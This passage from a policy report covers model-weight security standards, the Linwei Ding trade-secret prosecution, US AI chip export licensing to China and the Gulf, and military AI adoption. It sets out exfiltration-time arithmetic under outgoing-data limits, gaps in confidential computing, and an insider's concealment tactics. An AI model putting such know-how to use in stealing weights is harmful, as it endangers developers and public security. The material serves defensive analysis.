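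The experts were most hopeful about confidential computing. Companies already encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. With confidential computing, a sealed part of the processor holds the key, decrypts the weights internally, runs only approved code and releases only the model's answer. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine would see nothing useful. In 2024 the versions for AI chips offered no protection against an attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a 2026 draft standard still described this gap in commercial products.

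### How long copying takes

The experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Such a limit lets ordinary answers through but makes a file of several terabytes very slow to send out.

Kimi K3's weights fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief takes only 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, because models compressed this way still work fairly well. That would reduce Kimi K3 to 1.4 terabytes. Part of a model may also be useful to a thief, so developers should treat the theft of a tenth of its size in memory, or even less, as serious. For Kimi K3, a tenth is 280 gigabytes.

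| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes | Time to copy 280 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, over a link of 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 28 months | 6 months |
| 5 per cent of the 4-bit weights a year, or 70 gigabytes (SL4) | 20 years | 4 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 example) | 400 years | 80 years |

The SL5 limit, which looks the loosest of the three, applies to a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve anything that leaves. The SL3 example covers a single server where researchers run their own code, and the interfaces that serve customers have no such cap. RAND also suggests allowing up to 50 researchers one gigabyte a month each. If all 50 conspired, they would need 28 months to take out the full copy.

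By then the copy would have lost much of its value. If the compute needed to train an equally good model halves every eight months, the rate Egan gives, a rival could train one after 28 months with about an eleventh of the original compute. Stealing a fifth of the file would take only about six months, so the risk depends heavily on whether a partial copy is useful.

The limits also restrict legitimate use. At 70 gigabytes a year, one protected installation can send out about 190 megabytes a day, enough for some 95,000 answers of 350 words at roughly 2 kilobytes each. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would need about a thousand installations, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. This supports the experts who told RAND that strict limits would badly hamper legitimate use. Those who disagreed have a stronger case where only the developer's own staff use the model.

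Any such limit also depends on models staying large. If a much smaller model became dangerous, a thief could extract its weights quickly even under a strict limit. And a limit does not stop a rival from training on a model's answers.

### A standard for the fifth level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own AI research, which avoids much of the conflict between security and serving customers. They wrote the draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. About 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre firms are involved in the task force's technical work. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

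Their network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. Researchers work in the rest of the network. Each enclave sits in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Data over that limit travels between enclaves on encrypted disks, which may make it impractical to train one model at several sites. Staff can't bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the protected areas.

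The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It began with buildings and chips because they take years to plan. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic, among others, though being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues leave some basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

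### What developers claim and who can check

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Outsiders can't tell from these recommendations how well Google protects its weights today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described its controls in more general terms and called for independent security audits.

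When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect. The company reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 covers less than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

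Outsiders can verify little of this. RAND's security levels include outside tests. At SL2 an accredited firm tries to break in, and at SL3 an elite team tries with employee credentials and the source code. But a full account of a test would help attackers, and by SL4 the developer is supposed to keep important details of its defences secret. Experts can also disagree about whether a real system meets a level. A developer could still name the testers and the level they tested against without revealing much, and that would be better evidence than its own description of its controls.

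### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The Ding case shows how much an insider can take from a large AI company without taking any model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that, according to prosecutors, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. During that time Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company, and that while he was in China an intern used his badge so that he appeared to be at the office.

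Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors also had a Zhisuan document from November 2023, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023, shortly before he left Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

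A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025. After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets to benefit the People's Republic of China.

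Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out all seven economic espionage counts against Ding but let the trade-secret theft counts stand. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, against 10 for trade-secret theft, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Chhabria found too little evidence of such intent or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but not until late 2023.

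On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities.

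A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed Ding. Jurors saw evidence about more than 2,000 pages, which come to about 6 megabytes as plain text. Even under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, that much data could be sent out in 15 hours. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published in July, proposes a separate set of five levels for this kind of know-how. Know-how is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

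### How much the state should help

An AI developer pays the whole cost of its security, but if a hostile state steals its model, the harm extends far beyond the company. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this a market failure. In its 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, it argued that American developers were spending too little on security because any company that did enough to keep out China's best hackers would fall behind its competitors. It proposed zones where the government would speed up permits and power supplies for very large data centres and require strong security in return. Federal agencies would also help with staff screening and break-in tests.

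Some of this help is hard to buy elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues point out that only the government and its contractors can get the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified work. RAND thought SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

But strong security slows research, whoever pays for it. By SL4, RAND wants the security team to be able to veto product decisions. It also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, so a developer might have to rebuild tools that its researchers use every day. If every American company had to do this, they might all lose ground to Chinese developers, though not to each other. The faster permits that IFP proposes would make up for some of the delay.

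Government involvement would also bring more secrecy. Clearance rules could exclude many foreign researchers, and outside scientists would find it harder to examine what a company had built. The government could also take the weights itself. RAND notes that developers find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

The most ambitious form of state involvement would be a single national project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed one modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes the idea, arguing that many of the researchers needed would be Chinese nationals and that China would attack the project before it succeeded.

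### The sabotage argument

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state could threaten its rivals' survival either by having vastly better AI or by losing control of its AI. They therefore expect rivals to disable a project that seems close to achieving dominance. Rivals might start by spying on the project, then covertly spoil its training, then openly attack its cooling or power over the internet. Missile strikes would come late in the sequence, and the three men think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

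"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state probably could not protect its AI projects from sabotage by rivals. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper argues that if both sides understood this, neither would race for dominance. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

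On this view, very strong security can be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first, and for a similar reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They still want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and criminals. These aims are compatible at SL3 but begin to conflict at SL5, because a network that keeps out a state's thieves will also keep out many of its saboteurs.

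*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. It also warns that a policy of threatening attacks itself risks military escalation.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, while under MAIM a government would have to act first, on a guess about what a rival's data centre was going to produce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose inspections and agreed distinctions between dangerous projects and ordinary AI services, but both require rivals to cooperate. A state with enough access to sabotage a training run might also prefer to let it finish and copy the weights.

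## Selling chips to China and the Gulf under licence, April 2025 to autumn 2026

China could have run stolen weights on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. Chinese companies could buy it freely until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, received a similar notice about its MI308. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* put the expected losses on stock and orders at $5.5 billion for Nvidia and about $800 million for AMD. Nvidia had reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong, 13 per cent of its total, for the financial year that ended in January 2025.

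### From a ban to a share of the revenue

The ban lasted three months. In July the government assured both companies that it would approve their licences. During that spring's trade talks, American officials had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). After the reversal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

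In August the administration added a charge of 15 per cent on Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from selling the two chips in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubted that this was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application. Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) also quoted Moolenaar's complaint that the charge would give the government an incentive to license technology that improves Chinese AI. The White House answered that it could find "novel ways of raising historic revenue" while protecting national security.

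The deal raised very little revenue. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. It has the same processor speed as the H100, which the United States had kept from China since 2022, but has more memory.

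### The terms of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still requires a licence for every sale, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of speed, below 21,000 and, in a new test, a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

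| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the 2026 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits sit just above the MI325X and exclude Nvidia's next generation, to which the B200 belongs.

The rule also limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. A chip designed only for China, such as the H20, would therefore have an allowance of zero. The seller must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

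Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee must test a sample and confirm the specifications. The test guards against a seller shipping faster chips than it declared, but it can't show who will use them. BIS relies on the seller's statements for that. The seller must confirm that the buyer is not a military user, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any users in China and seven other countries who will rent the chips remotely. BIS says it will routinely check these statements by any method it thinks appropriate.

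One licence condition bars companies that rent out computing power, and their customers, from transferring model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, the condition would stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from publishing a model it had trained on licensed chips.

The rule does not mention the 25 per cent payment, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists it among the rule's conditions. The government collects the money through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously raised import duties on chips that meet the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy applies only to exports from the United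 States, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States for testing and is subject to duty on arrival. A duty on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed at a hearing that week. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes him as saying that with free access to Nvidia's chips, China's Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race".

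### Approved, shipped and installed

Export licences are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets a committee chairman publish them. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies applied between December 2025 and May 2026 to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

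The Russian technology site iXBT reviewed the documents in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). Of 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, returned nine without a decision and rejected one, and 23 were still pending. Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could each buy 150,000 chips. Baidu could buy 43,000, and three carmakers could buy about 17,000 between them. Alibaba got a much smaller share of what it wanted, with approval for 75,000 out of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today.

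BIS also returned five applications to send more than 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The January rule allows this because it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. The result is odd, because an American official could more easily approve an H200 for Alibaba in Hangzhou than in Malaysia, where an American inspector would have a better chance of seeing it.

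The US approved the sale of 272,000 chips, more than 30 per cent of the total, to companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing". *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew that list, and added them again only in June, after the approvals, which weakens the criticism slightly. But the Pentagon had already listed Tencent, which accounts for 150,000 of the 272,000 chips, in January 2025. Being on the list does not in itself bar a company from buying American goods.

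None of these numbers is a count of the chips that reached China. A licence lets a seller ship up to a stated quantity, but the seller may ship fewer or none. These chips also needed Beijing's permission to enter China. A delivered chip adds nothing to China's computing power until its owner installs it with servers, cables and electricity, and the owner may instead store or resell it.

Sellers had shipped none of the approved chips by 11 May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. According to Nvidia's accounts, H200 sales to China earned it $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October and under 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter before. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that comes to about 80,000 H200s in the later quarter and at most about 30,000 in the earlier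 one. Together they would be at most about an eighth of the chips BIS had approved, though that total includes AMD's chips.

H200 sales to China made up only 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors that the company had since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had approved. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* adds that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

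### Beijing's side of the bargain

China's government also held up sales. At the end of July 2025, within weeks of the H20's return, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any way for outsiders to control them. Chinese officials then pressed companies to avoid the H20. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator also told the largest companies to stop buying a weaker Nvidia chip.

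The H200 met similar resistance. On the day BIS posted its rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. The first H200s entered China only that summer, after Beijing began issuing its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent were the first to receive them, and most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. This appears to conflict with the American rule, which presumes refusal for sites outside China. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, because it is not on the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

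China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which American industry could not easily get elsewhere. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them, and factories outside China soon ran short. At talks in London in June, American negotiators agreed to lift several new export controls, including one on chip-design software, in return for more rare earths. In July, the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again. Bessent said of the exchange, "They had things we wanted, we had things they wanted."

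The second round began on 29 September 2025, when America's BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. The restrictions had previously applied only to the organisations named on the list, so a listed company could order through a subsidiary. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that a seller who knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer must find out how much it owns or apply for a licence.

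China responded within two weeks by requiring licences for more rare earths. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as the United States does over chips made abroad with American tools. China would review each licence application individually if the materials were for making advanced chips. Strict enforcement could have disrupted suppliers to TSMC and ASML, and through them Nvidia.

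Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. Both sides have since extended these suspensions by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule suspended until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the matching Chinese step on 9 November. Separately, Beijing has suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. That suspension lasts until 27 January, and People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that it also covers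 stricter checks on graphite.

The suspended rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because any company in China needs a licence to buy an H200, regardless of who owns the company. But subsidiaries of listed companies can still buy less sensitive items that their parents cannot, such as some parts for chip factories. The suspension is a real concession on export controls, which China obtained in exchange for supplying metals.

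The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials object to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or revenue. Earlier administrations had refused to discuss export controls in trade talks. This was useful because once a control is negotiable, the other side has a reason to acquire things to trade for it. But the United States still needed the metals, and it could have refused to bargain only if its factories had been able to wait for new mines and refineries.

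### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang told reporters in July 2025 that he wanted "the American tech stack to be the global standard", as the dollar is. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large project to another company's chips takes months of engineering. Huang argued that if Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they would keep writing for CUDA, their money would pay for Nvidia's research, and Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. If they couldn't, they would have to make Huawei's software work, and might later sell it to the rest of the world. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made the same case that month when he said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that such remarks had offended senior Chinese officials and helped turn them against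 the H20.

Opponents first argue that Chinese companies have engineers, data and money but lack computing power, so each American chip relieves their worst shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make in volume, not with the best American ones. He said it was better than any of those Chinese chips, above all in memory. He proposed setting the limit just above China's own best chips and raising it as they improved.

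Moolenaar's proposal would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without giving China a better chip than China could make itself. But the proposal limits the quality of the chips, and his own argument is about quantity. If Huawei can't make enough chips, a large order of equally good ones from Nvidia still adds to China's supply.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had roughly two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The 880,000 chips that BIS approved would have raised that total by more than 40 per cent, and the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have more than doubled it. Some requests may overlap, because both companies applied to supply the same customers, and buyers that expect to be cut back have reason to ask for too much. Even so, the applications strongly suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they had.

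The two arguments predict different outcomes for Huawei if Chinese companies can buy H200s freely for a year. Unsold chips or production cuts at Huawei would show that American sales had taken business from it, as Huang said they would. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the H200s would simply have added to China's computing power, without reducing Huawei's revenue or taking its customers. Huawei's inventory and order books would be the best evidence. The next best would be the number of new Chinese models that run only on CUDA, because a developer that keeps its code working on both kinds of chip is not dependent on Nvidia, however many H200s it buys.

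Sales since 2025 have been too small and irregular for this test. Each time Washington allowed sales, Beijing restricted them, and smugglers were supplying some of the same customers. On the evidence so far, the scarcity argument is stronger in the short run, because Huawei makes so few chips that it is unlikely to have trouble selling them. The dependence argument may be right about the longer term, but only if Beijing cooperates. China's government decides how many American chips its companies may import, so it can let in enough to cover a shortage while still requiring them to build on Huawei. Its behaviour suggests that it shares Huang's view of dependence and so wants to avoid it.

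If the United States never intends to stop selling chips to China, making China dependent on them won't restrain the Chinese army. The United States would still gain revenue and influence over technical standards, which may be worth having.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bargained from a different position, with cheap energy and money to invest but no large chip or model industry of their own. The Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip purchases, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, the same week Trump visited both countries and announced agreements with each government.

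G42, an Emirati technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, was to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. OpenAI and several American partners joined Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project on the site, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

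In return, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, to keep chips from being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. American companies would run much of the computing in Abu Dhabi. G42 had already removed Huawei's equipment and sold its Chinese investments to satisfy Washington before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

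The chips came slowly, because BIS still had to approve each licence and American officials argued for months over security and the promised investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The GB300 belongs to the generation after the H200. If each GB300 is counted as one B300-class processor, 35,000 of them have about the computing power of 124,000 H100s, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

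Those were again permissions to ship, not confirmed deliveries. That month Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and held licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, or about 6,800 and 19,000 H100 equivalents respectively. The documents that Mast released concern Chinese customers, so they do not show how much of the Gulf's allowance had arrived by late 2026. Even if all of G42's 35,000 chips arrived, they would use only around 70 megawatts of a campus planned for 5,000, assuming about two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

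The United States thus allowed the Gulf states newer chips than China, in return for much more American involvement. If a Gulf government broke its promises, American operators could refuse to serve it, and BIS could withhold the next licence. A Chinese buyer, by contrast, would run its H200s in its own building with its own engineers. The campus in Abu Dhabi is on Emirati soil, however, and the emirate's ruler could seize the hardware in a crisis. He would then have a large stock of chips but no supplier of replacements.

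Critics in Congress worried more about covert misuse, especially that Chinese companies would rent the chips through intermediaries. Supporters, including Sacks, replied that a data centre's racks are easy to count and that Huawei would fill any gap the United States left. Counting racks would reveal a missing chip, but an inspector would have to examine the operator's accounts to find a hidden Chinese customer.

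## Putting AI to work in armies, governments and firms, 2025 to 2026

A country can have the best chips in its data centres and still gain little if its army, ministries and companies don't change how they work. Two political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, have tried to explain why some countries that have a new technology benefit from it more than others. Their theories lead to different expectations about the United States and China.

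### Horowitz: money and disruption

Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain how military innovations spread, and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that an armed force's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organisation. Cost depends partly on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial, since armies can copy commercial technology more easily than purely military technology. An innovation is most disruptive when it changes what a force thinks its main job is, or lowers the standing of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

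His favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval war.

For the United States, the theory predicts quick adoption where AI speeds up an existing job and resistance where it threatens a prestigious one. According to Horowitz, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI, met little resistance because no important group of officers stood to lose from it. His example of resistance was the military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

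China can also afford AI, although American export controls raise the price. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should find AI easier to adopt because they have fewer established ways of fighting a modern war to give up. But Horowitz noted that China's navy had practised carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to master them. He expected the American lead to shrink if commercial AI is easy to turn to military use. If the most useful military systems need secret research or enormous computing power, the countries already ahead would keep their advantage for longer.

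The main objection is that an army may fail to adopt something because it doesn't want it. Horowitz had tested his theory on 233 terrorist groups and found that newer ones, which he assumed were less bureaucratic, took up suicide bombing more often. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, replied that he had counted every group that never used suicide attacks as unable to use them. When they added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles a group's enemy had, Horowitz's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. They accept that organisation matters in other cases, including drones.

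The same problem arises with AI. If a Chinese general keeps a model out of command decisions, the reason may be that he is unable to use it or that the Communist Party doesn't want a machine making those decisions. Evidence that an army has tried and failed to adopt AI is therefore more useful than evidence that it hasn't adopted it.

### Ding: the country that spreads it widest

Ding, of George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that inventing a general-purpose technology matters less than spreading it through the whole economy. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefit only when other things change to suit it. Factories, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. On this view,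 a country needs many ordinary engineers who can make such changes more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

Ding had already applied this to armies in *Engines of Power* (2021), written with Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and slowly, and partly by making the economy behind the army more productive. Armies also depend on civilian talent and industry to use these technologies. Russia's forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia had a weak electrical industry and could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

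The theory favours the United States. Ding judges it better placed to train the people AI requires, whereas China does better on research spending, scientific papers and patents than on software engineering and adoption by companies. The theory also predicts that neither army will see most of the benefit for many years. Ding and Dafoe disagree on this with scholars who expect commercial technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. DeepSeek's fast imitation of OpenAI's o1 fits those scholars' view, but a country that copies a model in months may still need a generation to train the engineers.

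*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner raises the most serious objection, that the theory explains the past but offers little guidance for the present, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. It also leaves out politics, including who loses when a new technology spreads. Ding concedes that the politics needs more study. His partial explanation is that the benefits of spreading a technology are scattered across many industries, so no single group lobbies hard for it.

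The long delay makes the theory even harder to test. If AI has changed little after three years, that fits both Ding's theory and the view that AI isn't very useful. The delay may also be shorter this time. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread.

David Kang raised a different problem, China's size. With four times as many people, China could match the American economy at a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that power also depends on efficiency, and that China's economy is about 65 per cent the size of America's, still below the 71 per cent that Japan's reached at its peak in the 1990s.

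### Two million users at the Pentagon

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* puts their combined value at up to $800 million. That ceiling doesn't show how much the Pentagon spent or what it used.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million staff could use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start using it immediately, so part of the early growth came from staff following that instruction. By February 2026 the site had passed one million "unique users", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, but that figure includes anyone who tried it once.

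Later counts are hard to compare. In May, Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, quoted the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying that the department's AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million within a year. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, called them daily users and dated the 80,000 to the December launch. "Daily" is probably a mistake, since other reports of the figure don't use it. In September, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the most useful count, because it covers a defined period. Two million is about two-thirds of the workforce, so GenAI.mil is clearly more than a trial, though a weekly count can't show whether people got more done.

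Most of the known uses are office work. Staff told reporters that GenAI.mil was good for memos, slides and award recommendations, and some doubted that it could do much more. Pentagon officials also said they used AI to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). When OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT, it listed tasks such as summarising policy, drafting contract documents and preparing compliance checklists (Executive Gov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The version it promised was approved only for unclassified work. By July, users had also built more than 100,000 custom agents, programs that carry out a set task with a model's help (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), but it is unclear from that number how many are still in use.

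Michael divides the Pentagon's use of AI into office work, intelligence and fighting, and says that fighting is the main priority. The large user numbers come almost entirely from office work, where saving time is still valuable because the Pentagon produces so much paperwork.

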